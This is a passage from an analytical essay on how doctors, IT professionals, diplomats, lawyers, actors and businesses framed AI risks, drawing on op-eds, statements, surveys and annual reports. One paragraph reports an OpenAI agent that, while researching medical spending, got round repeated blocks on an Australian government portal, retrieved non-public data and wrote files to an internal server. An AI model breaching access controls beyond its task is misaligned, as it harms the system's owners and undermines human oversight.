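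The number of Swedish op-eds on AI rose sharply from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and those about short-term risks increased most. So even in the year of the extinction statement, they were mainly about nearer problems. The argument about distraction also started early in Sweden. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* printed a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later, a month before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, it printed another, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second piece, also worked on the study, but a different coder classified her piece.

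This is a small sample from one country, and it ends before the Bletchley Park summit. The coders split the pieces between them, so nobody can tell how often they would have agreed. They also grouped writers by type of employer, so a hospital doctor and a software salesman could appear in the same row. Seeing how particular professions differed therefore requires reading what their members wrote.

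### Doctors

*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues, 2023), published in *BMJ Global Health* in May 2023, was the fullest early warning from health professionals. It mentioned harm to patients. Its example, reported in the Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), was an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment.

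Their main argument, though, was about dangers outside the hospital. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* sets them out in order:

- Governments, companies and others can use AI to manipulate voters and watch citizens. At least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance.
- Weapons that choose and attack human targets without supervision could be cheap to mass-produce and could kill "at an industrial scale".
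- Automation could eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade, and unemployment is strongly associated with ill health.

They turned only then to self-improving artificial general intelligence, which they called an "existential threat to humanity". They joined calls for a moratorium until governments had properly regulated the development and use of AI.

Two habits of their field probably shaped this list. Public health specialists look for the causes of illness in work, politics and war, so unemployment and killer drones can both count as medical subjects. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) notes that some of the authors also belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for explaining what a nuclear war would do to human health. Its members were used to arguing that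 doctors must prevent a disaster because they could not treat its victims, and that argument is easy to apply to AI.

Most doctors do not seem to have followed them. In May 2025 Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner, complained that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat from artificial general intelligence. *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025) applied the standard arguments about misuse and loss of control to medicine. Attackers might alter patients' records or interfere with monitoring equipment. A system told to improve maternal health might force women to be sterilised, since women who cannot become pregnant cannot die in childbirth. Armitage wanted doctors to press for safeguards, as IPPNW had done over nuclear weapons.

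Five days earlier, Armitage had published a separate piece on the harm AI was already doing to health. He combined the two subjects that September in a journal article, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, which discusses algorithmic bias, unsafe recommendations and breaches of privacy before the more distant threat. Like Altman in 2015, he evidently worried about more than one danger at once.

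In September 2026 Armitage and two colleagues founded Physicians for AI Safety. Its one-sentence statement closely follows the 2023 extinction statement, but replaces "the risk of extinction" with "severe harm". *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Armitage explains that the statement is short so that doctors can sign it without endorsing a forecast or a policy. The vaguer wording helps with that, but it also means that a signature reveals even less about what the signer fears.

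*Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, 2026), an op-ed by the three founders, describes a recent case in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics. When the portal repeatedly blocked it, the agent found ways round the blocks, retrieved non-public information and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, by email to a public inbox. The prime minister disclosed it on 24 September. The agent is not thought to have reached any personal information, so the harm was slight, but doctors could now point to a real case in a health service.

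The large medical associations were concerned instead with the role of doctors. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", on the grounds that AI should strengthen human judgement rather than replace it. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in August 2026 insisting that doctors remain central to patient care.

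A few weeks later Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Six physicians' organisations replied on 1 October with a joint *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026). According to Littrell's *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (2026), they objected that portraying AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise.

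Within about a week, one group of doctors compared AI to nuclear war and another defended the value of a medical degree. The second group speaks for far more doctors. Its position also protects their work, though a patient harmed by a bad diagnosis does need an accountable human to complain to.

Ruth Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 article, wrote about a narrower danger in October 2026. She argued in IPPNW's *Vital Signs* (2026) that AI increases the risk of nuclear war, that its integration into nuclear weapons systems is under way and irreversible, and that "we must eliminate nuclear weapons". IPPNW had wanted to abolish these weapons for decades before anyone connected them to AI, so in Entman's terms, Mitchell named AI as a new cause but recommended the same treatment.

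### IT professionals

The most direct denial came from BCS, the UK's professional body for IT. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, it invited people to sign a letter that begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". According to BCS, more than 1,370 people signed. The signers expected AI to be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They did not explain what would happen if those decisions went wrong, which is what worried the signers of the extinction statement.

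BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the signers expected AI to become a trusted co-pilot, not to "grow up like The Terminator". His comment, like Bezos's remark about instincts, does not address Altman's 2015 argument.

The letter mentions no harm that AI was already causing, although the organisers' hope for "ethical, inclusive AI" suggests they had bias in mind. They proposed professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation. Parmar wanted licensed professionals to create and manage AI. BCS preferred to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, and its advisers argued that a pause would only help bad actors, because not every country or organisation would comply.

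The recommendation for more IT worker standards came from an organisation that sets them. It had an obvious interest in making that recommendation, but it also had relevant experience, because competent staff and careful testing do prevent many software failures. A licensing scheme would be less useful if even the most competent people in the field did not know how to control a system.

BCS's letter, *The future of AI*, was not a poll of the profession, although Parmar said it showed what "the tech community" believed. Its signers included emeritus professors and people who ran a think tank and a charity. Later letters don't show whether British IT workers have changed their minds. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and George Hotz of the driver-assistance company comma.ai signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026. Both are company founders, and the statement criticised one company's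 conduct, so someone could sign it and still agree with everything in the BCS letter.

### Diplomats and former heads of government

In about 2015, Henry Kissinger nearly skipped a session on AI at a conference on transatlantic issues, but he stayed because the speaker was describing a program that would soon challenge the champions of the board game Go. Three years later, in his *Atlantic* essay "How the Enlightenment Ends," he asked whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand.

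He had three concerns. The first was that AI would misread its instructions because it lacks context, which he thought more likely than machines turning on their makers. He cited Tay, a chatbot that was meant to make friendly conversation but began producing racist remarks, and warned that small deviations of this kind might "cascade into catastrophic departures". The second was that AI might change how people think. He argued that Go players had used the game to learn strategies for the rest of life, whereas the program AlphaGo played only to win, and beat them with moves nobody had conceived. The third was that AI might reach correct conclusions without being able to explain them, leaving societies unable to interpret their own world.

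He worried most that AI could gradually diminish human competence. This danger is hard to classify because nobody has to die, so it hardly resembles Musk's or Altman's warnings. But if humanity could no longer understand or direct its affairs, it might have lost its prospects permanently, which would make the danger existential on the definition used here.

As a remedy, Kissinger suggested a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision. This proposal reflects his background as a former secretary of state, since commissions are a familiar way for governments to consult people like him. His background is less evident in his concerns. Although he made his name writing about nuclear strategy, he does not discuss weapons, and he complains that governments are more interested in AI's uses for security than in its effects on the human condition.

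Kissinger's essay is weak on the question of who sets an AI's goals. He claims that AI "establishes its own objectives", unlike earlier automation, but he also says that AlphaGo had a single purpose, to win. Its designers had chosen that purpose. The distinction affects what people should do about the danger, because choosing goals carefully will help only if developers set them.

Former heads of government have since put AI's present harms first. The Elders, an organisation of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, published a declaration by former presidents and prime ministers, AI specialists and Nobel prize winners. They wrote that the harms of AI "are already visible, and expanding rapidly", and rejected the claims that technology moves too fast for governments to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety.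 Former leaders might be expected to have more faith in regulation than Kissinger showed, and perhaps to be better at recognising bad reasons governments give for not regulating.

### Lawyers

Practising lawyers first encountered the dangers of AI in their own paperwork. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. That December, US Chief Justice John Roberts devoted most of his annual report on the federal courts to AI. He mentioned invented cases, the risk of giving confidential information to a chatbot, and possible bias where courts use software to assess defendants. He also said AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers that their existing duties of competence, confidentiality and honesty towards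 the court applied to their use of generative AI.

In all of this commentary, the harm was unfair treatment of a client or defendant, and the remedy was to apply rules that lawyers already knew. That approach comes naturally to people who work from precedent and can lose their licence for misleading a judge. It is a sensible response to false citations, but it requires an identifiable person responsible for the mistake, so it is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks into a portal on its own initiative.

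The lawyers who signed warnings of catastrophe were mostly professors. Legal scholars signed the 2023 extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* three years later. Its main charge is that a company misled investors and the public, which a lawyer can recognise as a familiar wrong without having a view on superintelligence.

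### Writers and actors

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 and its actors in July. Pay in the streaming era was the largest issue, but both unions also wanted limits on AI. The writers' agreement that September barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. In November the actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice. Meanwhile, thousands of authors signed an open letter from the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, asking AI companies to get permission and pay for the books used to train their models.

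The danger in each case was that a company would use someone's work or likeness to replace them without paying. Writers and actors asked for remedies that their unions, contracts and copyrights could deliver. The strikers won binding limits within months, whereas the people who signed the pause letter in March had nothing to withhold from the laboratories.

Some film-makers did talk about larger dangers. The director Christopher Nolan, whose film about the atomic bomb physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer came out that summer, shared the view that superintelligent AI posed an existential risk, according to the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*.

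By March 2026, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The American Federation of Teachers also endorsed it, as did a legal advocacy group and several organisations that campaign about loss of control, including the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Actors worried about digital replicas and campaigners worried about extinction can both want humans in charge, though they may mean quite different things by it.

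### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement signed by people from most of these professions. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably. They defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signers at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000.

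The proposed prohibition went further than the six-month pause in the institute's 2023 letter because it had no end date, but less far because it would leave companies free to build more powerful AI as long as it stayed below superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

The new signatories from national security drew the most attention. Fortune (2025) lists Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, alongside Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release under a later date, includes some officials' reasons. Jon Wolfsthal,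 a former arms control official on Obama's National Security Council, wrote that a technology as lethal as humanity "must not be unleashed" until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control. Arms controllers are used to demanding this kind of proof before they trust a dangerous system.

In 2018 Kissinger worried that people would stop understanding their world, and he wanted a commission to think about the problem. Wolfsthal later wanted developers held back because he worried that people would lose control of a lethal technology. This is a large change in what former officials said in public. But they are different people, and the press release includes no explanation of Mullen's signature, so this is weak evidence of what retired officers in general believe.

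Two actors who signed the one-sentence statement on superintelligence had different concerns. Stephen Fry feared "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Joseph Gordon-Levitt's concerns were nearly all near-term. He asked whether AI needed to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising, and Gizmodo notes that he had written an op-ed against Meta's chatbots. A count of signatures would include both men as opponents of superintelligence without showing this difference.

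The press release encourages this breadth by listing economic displacement first, and lost freedoms, dignity and national security before human extinction. An actor signed the superintelligence statement because of what chatbots do to children, which one would not expect if talk of superintelligence distracted people from present harms. This is only one case, but it suggests that a campaign about the more distant danger can recruit people through the nearer ones.

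### What can be said about professions in general

One or two texts cannot represent a profession, and people who write op-eds or organise letters usually feel more strongly than their colleagues. Of the sources here, only the Swedish count can be used to estimate proportions. In both the count and the other sources, practitioners who wrote about a risk usually chose one that already existed.

The professions' proposed remedies reflected their work even more closely than their fears did. BCS asked for professional standards, the bar association for duties that lawyers already owed, and the actors for contract clauses. Self-interest would explain this, but so would experience, since people tend to recommend what they have seen work. A profession asking for a rule that mainly burdened its own members would be better evidence of disinterested concern, but none of these texts clearly contains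 such a request.

Catastrophic language was more common among these professions in 2025 and 2026 than in 2018, mostly because new people and organisations had started using it. Only a few individuals appear more than once. Mitchell and Armitage were already worried about catastrophe in the first of their texts discussed here. Steve Wozniak signed the Future of Life Institute's letters calling for more research in 2015, a pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. His views may have hardened, or he may simply have accepted the organisers' wording. Nobody in this material dismisses catastrophic risk and later warns about it.

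## What do surveys and company filings show about business fears?

Surveys and annual reports show that businesses paid far more attention to AI's risks after 2022, mainly to risks that could hurt a company. These sources also cover executives, risk managers and programmers who would never write an op-ed or sign an open letter about AI. Very few surveys included questions about catastrophe, so they are a poor guide to whether fear of it grew.

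### A poll of 119 chief executives

In mid-June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement, the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld polled chief executives at an online summit. The 119 who answered included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Egan reported for CNN, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, that 34 per cent thought AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8 per cent in five. The other 58 per cent said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

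The word "could" makes these figures hard to interpret. An executive who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully give the same answer as one who thought it likely. So the poll does not show that 42 per cent expected humanity to die out, or even that they thought about it much. The headline of Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) presents a judgement that something was possible as a fear. The answers CNN lists also leave a gap, because an executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in 30 years could not truthfully choose either of the two dates or "never".

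Taylor mentions that the summit was invitation-only. Chief executives who accept an invitation from Yale may follow AI news more closely than those who decline, or may enjoy a debate, and nobody knows whether this raised or lowered the result. The sample was also small, and the 8 per cent who chose five years were about ten people. Even if the 119 respondents had been a random sample, the 42 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

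In a separate question, 42 per cent said that the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58 per cent said it was not. If all the executives answered both questions, at least 16 per cent said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated (58 + 58 − 100). They may have been thinking of a catastrophe that people would survive, such as a huge cyberattack. Since 87 per cent said that AI's potential opportunity was not overstated, at least 29 per cent, by the same arithmetic, said this and also that AI could destroy humanity (42 + 87 − 100).

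Executives give quite different answers when asked about their own firms. The Conference Board, a US think tank whose members are businesses, surveyed 130 executives, largely from US public companies, for its report *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Asked which AI risks mattered most to their company, 58 per cent named cybersecurity and data breaches, 33 per cent privacy, 28 per cent problems with putting AI into operation, and 27 per cent lawsuits. Because the question was about the company, these answers do not show that executives had stopped worrying about extinction since 2023. On society as a whole, 75 per cent expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years, and 41 per cent expected it to worsen inequality.

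### McKinsey changes its question

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed managers and staff about AI every year since 2017, and about its risks since 2019. Answers about risk barely changed over the first four years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) found no substantial increase since 2019 in the share of organisations acting on any AI risk. In 2020, cybersecurity was the only risk that most respondents said their companies were working on, according to VentureBeat's *The state of machine learning in 2020*, and the share who considered fairness a relevant risk fell from 26 to 24 per cent. Google and Microsoft had been publishing principles on bias since 2018, but they had evidently not persuaded their customers.

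The share of respondents who said their organisations were managing cybersecurity risks from AI appeared to fall from 51 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, according to McKinsey's *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk*. A change in the survey question is a more likely explanation than companies relaxing in the year after ChatGPT came out. In 2022 McKinsey asked about AI in general, but in 2023 and 2024 it asked only about generative AI, which many companies had barely begun to use. In the same 2023 survey, 53 per cent acknowledged cybersecurity as a risk of generative AI, according to McKinsey's *Cybersecurity in the age of generative AI*, so some respondents recognised the risk but their organisations were not yet managing it.

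McKinsey again asked about AI in general for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). Respondents said their organisations were acting on an average of four risks, up from two in 2022. Some 51 per cent of those whose organisations used AI had seen it cause harm at least once, and nearly a third of respondents reported harm from inaccurate output. Inaccuracy was also the risk that the most organisations were trying to reduce (54 per cent). Organisations were more likely to act on a risk that had already caused them trouble, which suggests that experience drove much of the new caution.

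The doubling from two risks to four is probably real but may be exaggerated. The 2020 survey covered ten kinds of risk and the 2025 survey 14, and people tend to tick more boxes on a longer list. McKinsey also asks these questions only of people whose organisations use AI. They made up half the sample in 2022 (744 of 1,492) and 88 per cent in 2025 (1,753 of 1,993), so the 2025 group includes many late adopters that the 2022 group did not.

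The survey's list of 14 risks did not include catastrophe. The closest option was "unauthorized or unintended action", which could describe a chatbot that issues a refund by mistake or a system that escapes control. A manager worried about superintelligence therefore had no way to report that specific fear.

The latest edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Its results are hard to compare with earlier editions because it splits cybersecurity into two risks, attacks on technical flaws and attacks that trick people, and reports risk figures separately for the few companies that profit most from AI and for everyone else. The companies that profit most were acting on more risks. They also use AI more widely, which fits the idea that companies become more cautious as they use AI more.

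The comparison is much better for jobs. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, and in 2026, 39 per cent did. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same results among the 552 people who answered in both years, so the rise reflects people changing their minds and not just different people answering.

Expectations of workforce cuts rose even though the previous year's had been too high, with only 14 per cent of respondents reporting that AI had reduced their workforce. They rose while Altman and other AI executives were publicly softening their warnings about jobs. But the respondents may not all have been worried, since a manager might welcome a smaller payroll, and only 13 per cent said that AI made them anxious about their own career.

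### Risk managers and the wording of categories

Each year the insurer Allianz asks risk managers to pick the most important business risks for the year ahead. Allianz (2026) collected votes from 3,338 of them in 97 countries and territories. AI came second, up from tenth in 2025, the largest rise of any risk. According to Insurance Business' *AI vaults to second-biggest business threat in Allianz Risk Barometer*, 42 per cent chose cyber incidents, 32 per cent AI and 29 per cent business interruption.

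The label changed between the two editions. The tenth-place category in 2025 was new technologies, with AI and autonomous machines among the examples. In 2026 AI had its own category, and Allianz's examples included implementation problems, liability and misinformation. Seeing "artificial intelligence" on the list probably reminded some people to choose it. But a narrower category would normally attract fewer votes, so the new label is unlikely to account for the whole jump.

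Allianz reports that close to half of these risk managers thought AI brought their industry more benefits than risks, while a fifth thought the opposite. In July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* noted that clearly confirmed losses from AI remained few, and that AI would not rank among the main causes of loss if judged by insurance claims alone. A vote about the year ahead cannot show whether the risk managers' concern is premature or mistaken. The examples Allianz gave would also steer respondents towards thinking of court cases and failed projects rather than extinction.

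The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting, asks a broader question of a more mixed group. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it surveyed over 1,300 experts from universities, governments and charities as well as business, so only some of them are practitioners. When asked for the single risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", 4 per cent chose "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". That risk ranked eighth and was new to the top ten.

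AI came second in Allianz's survey and eighth in the forum's, in the same month. The results are compatible because Allianz let people choose several risks to business, while the forum let them choose only one risk to the world. An expert who thought war was the most urgent danger and AI the next would not count towards the forum's 4 per cent for AI. The forum also lists misinformation (fifth, with 7 per cent) and cyber insecurity (ninth, with 3 per cent) separately, and someone worried about deepfakes or AI-assisted hacking might well have chosen one of those.

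The forum also asks how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, which means the experts expected it to do more damage later than soon. Dawn's *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026* describes this as "climbing", but both ranks come from the same survey, so they don't show a rise over time.

Comparing editions gives a flatter picture:

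| Edition | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

The series starts in 2024 because the forum previously grouped AI with other new technologies. Over these three years, experts hardly changed where they ranked AI among the world's long-term dangers. Absolute concern could still have risen if every risk seemed worse in 2026 than in 2024. Still, the forum's long-term ranking is the closest thing to a repeated measure of concern about large-scale harm from AI, and it did not move the way the Allianz ranking did. It also covers much more than loss of control, since the forum's chapter on AI discusses labour markets, societies and military applications.

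### Programmers and superintelligence

In its 2018 annual survey, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's technical questions, asked programmers what was most dangerous about increasingly advanced AI. The choices were AI surpassing human intelligence, algorithms making important decisions, changing definitions of fairness when algorithms decide instead of people, and the automation of jobs. Each drew very roughly a quarter of the votes. Nearly three-quarters of respondents were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers.

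The share who chose superintelligence is surprisingly large for a year when, according to Etzioni, few AI scientists worried about it. But respondents had to choose one danger, so their answers don't show how worried they were. A programmer who thought all four dangers were slight could still choose superintelligence as the most dramatic, and one who was seriously worried about both superintelligence and unfairness had to leave one out.

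The website did not keep asking about superintelligence. When AI returned as a major subject in 2023, most of the questions were about the coding tools that programmers had started to use. In 2024 respondents could choose among ethical concerns including misinformation, missing credit for sources, and bias, but not superintelligence. Almost four in five chose misinformation, more than any other concern. In 2025, 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it, while 64 per cent said AI was no threat to their job, down slightly from the year before. The answers show that programmers grew warier of the tools as they used them more, but not whether they feared superintelligence more or less in 2025 than in 2018.

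### How many companies mention AI as a risk

Unlike surveys, which executives can ignore, annual reports are mandatory for listed companies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 US Form 10-K filings for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4 per cent in filings for 2020 to 43 per cent in filings for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. Companies averaged only 2.7 distinct sentences on AI risk, although the risk sections of the largest US companies run to about 13 pages.

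The share of companies that mentioned AI when describing their business grew much more slowly, from 12 per cent to nearly 25 per cent. By 2024, 26 per cent of companies presented AI as a risk without presenting it as part of their business, and only 7 per cent did the reverse. A bank or property company may reasonably worry about AI it does not use, because criminals and competitors use it. But companies also had a legal incentive to warn about AI rather than boast about it, since warnings reduced their legal risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission had repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, and had fined some for it.

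The largest companies mention AI risk most often. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that 12 per cent of the Standard and Poor's 500, an index of 500 of the biggest US companies, disclosed a material AI risk in 2023, and 72 per cent did so in filings available by 15 August 2025. The figure between those dates was 58 per cent, according to Vien's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a ‘material risk’* (2025), which adds that the count includes robotics and automation as well as newer kinds of AI. By December 2025, the Conference Board's count was 83 per cent. Some of that last increase may come from companies that had not yet filed by mid-August, rather than from new concern about AI.

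In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 listed UK companies. They also graded how informative each passage was. The lowest grade was for boilerplate that could appear in any report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". To count as substantive, a passage had to explain how the harm would arise and give concrete safeguards, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given date.

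| Year of publication | S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risk | UK reports mentioning AI risk | UK reports with substantive AI risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | – | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | – | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 12% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 58% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 72% by August, 83% by December | 41.2% | 4.3% |

US companies mostly file early in the year after the one they are reporting on. With the dates aligned, about 4 per cent of all US public companies and of UK listed companies mentioned AI risk in documents from 2021, and just over 40 per cent of each did in documents from 2025. Jaworski and Sutton used a different method in a country with different securities law, so this agreement is a good reason to trust the trend. Continental Europe seems to have followed the same trend. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape*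 (2026) found a clear turning point after 2023 among the 350 companies in the S&P Europe index.

In Britain, too, larger companies are more likely to mention AI risk. In 2025, 68.6 per cent of reports from the 100 largest listed companies did so, compared with only 6.4 per cent of those from companies on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules. The overall figure can therefore fall almost anywhere between 6 and 83 per cent, depending on which companies are counted. Of 20 reports from companies that run data infrastructure, 11 mentioned using AI but only two mentioned any risk from it.

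The last two columns of the table show that 643 UK reports mentioned AI risk in 2025, but only 67 of them were mainly substantive. Almost four-fifths of the 643 named a particular area of risk, such as new regulation, without explaining how it would cause harm or what the company was doing about it. Most companies that mentioned AI risk therefore told investors little of use, either because they did not know how to say more or because they had chosen not to.

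### Falling behind counts as a risk

Jaworski and Sutton sorted the risks into ten categories, and a report could fall into several. The table gives the share of all UK reports in each.

| Category of AI risk | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and competition | 1.7% | 5.9% | 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.9% | 4.1% | 25.7% |
| Operational and technical failure | 1.6% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
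| Regulation and compliance | 1.5% | 5.1% | 20.5% |
| Reputation and ethics | 1.3% | 3.4% | 15.9% |
| Suppliers and other third parties | 0.3% | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Effects on the workforce | 0.3% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Environment | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| National security | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Competition ranks first among the AI risks companies cite. In the US filings, competitive risk usually meant falling behind, either by losing customers to a rival with better AI or by failing to adopt it fast enough. A company with this worry will probably want to use more AI, sooner. The totals should be read with that in mind, because the 43 per cent of US companies that mention AI as a risk include these companies as well as those that worry about biased software.

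Other companies were afraid that AI would not work. The Conference Board found that reputation was the most common concern among S&P 500 companies in 2025, cited by 38 per cent. The largest group of these, 45 companies, feared that AI projects would fail to deliver what they had promised or would fit badly into the business. Another 42 feared mistakes in front of customers, and 24 feared mishandling private data. The fear that AI would not work is nearly the opposite of Altman's 2015 warning about a machine that was too good at reaching its goal.

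Cybersecurity was the next most common concern. The share of S&P 500 companies citing it stayed at 20 per cent in 2024 and 2025, while the share disclosing any AI risk rose from 58 to 72 per cent. The companies that had started to mention AI were therefore adding other concerns, many of them legal. Forty-one companies cited fragmented or changing regulation, often with the EU's AI Act in mind, and 24 cited intellectual property, such as disputes over the data used to train models.

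The studies differ on which risk comes first. Legal risk leads in the filings of the 50 US companies that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read closely, with an average of 11 sentences per filing, compared with eight on competition, five on harm to society and two on reputation. The ranking depends heavily on how researchers draw the categories, so it is less reliable than the broad list of risks. The Conference Board, for example, classed a failed AI project as a reputational risk, but it could just as sensibly be classed as an operational or strategic one.

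Concerns about society did become more common. The number of UK reports mentioning misinformation rose from one in 2020 to 162 in 2025, and the number mentioning effects on the workforce rose from three to 132. In the US sample, about 30 per cent of the large technology companies, and a similar share of randomly chosen ones, mentioned discrimination or toxic content. These are near-term risks, and neither research team found a group of companies warning about loss of control.

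Jaworski and Sutton had no category for it, so they may have missed it. As a partial check, they gave the language model 100 risk passages without the fixed list and let it invent its own labels. It produced 107 labels for the 96 passages it classified, and when the researchers merged these into broad themes, all of them fitted the ten categories. A hundred passages is too few to rule out a rare warning in the 9,821 reports, but enough to show that such warnings were not common.

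### How often the classifiers were wrong

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked a random 385 of their 110,000 keyword matches and found only two that were not about AI. They did not measure how many passages about AI the search missed, so their figures are probably slightly low.

Sorting the passages is harder. Two of the researchers labelled the sentences independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for risks to society, 0.80 for legal risks and 0.75 for reputation, but only 0.60 for competition. People evidently find it hard to decide when a sentence about a fast-moving market is a warning.

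Jaworski and Sutton tested their language model on 474 passages that a person had also labelled. The model found about 98 of the 101 passages that really were about AI risk, a recall of 0.97. It flagged about 120 passages in total, of which about 22 were false alarms, a precision of 0.82.

The model thus overcounts risk passages by nearly a fifth. If a fifth of the reports counted each year were mistakes, the true figure would still have risen roughly fifteenfold, from about 2 per cent in 2020 to about 33 per cent in 2025. However, the error rate might have been different in the early years, because all the test passages came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024.

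The labels for the ten categories are much less reliable. Jaworski and Sutton measured agreement by dividing the number of labels that the model and the person shared by the number that either had used. If the model labels a passage as cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, and the person labels it only as cybersecurity, they share one label out of three and score 0.33, which was also the average. The researchers may be right that many of the model's extra labels were valid, but a gap of one or two percentage points between categories in the table means very little.

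The test itself was also almost certainly biased in the model's favour. A single person labelled the passages, then reviewed only the disagreements with the model and decided which label was right, so mistakes they shared went uncorrected. The true precision and recall are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published figures.

The model was least accurate at identifying actual harm. It flagged 40 of the test passages as describing an incident that AI had caused, but none of them did. Jaworski and Sutton therefore read every passage the model had flagged this way in the full collection. Across more than six years of reports, they found five passages, in four reports, about something that had actually happened.

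### What silence about extinction means

Companies disclosed a real AI incident in only four of 9,821 annual reports, yet half of the respondents in McKinsey's 2025 survey whose organisations used AI had seen it cause some harm. The two groups differ, because McKinsey surveyed people at all levels in 105 countries, and much of the harm was probably too small to interest shareholders. Even so, companies clearly leave things out of their annual reports that their staff know to be true, so their silence about extinction is not good evidence that their executives dismiss the risk.

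Three-quarters of the executives in the Conference Board's survey expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale, yet Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of displaced workers in the 50 US filings they read closely.

The law produces this pattern, since filings exist to inform investors. Knowing that AI might kill everyone would not help an investor choose between an airline and a bank. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) also calls the drafting "inherently defensive". A shareholder who loses money after a data breach can sue a company that failed to mention hackers, but companies face no such lawsuits for failing to mention human extinction.

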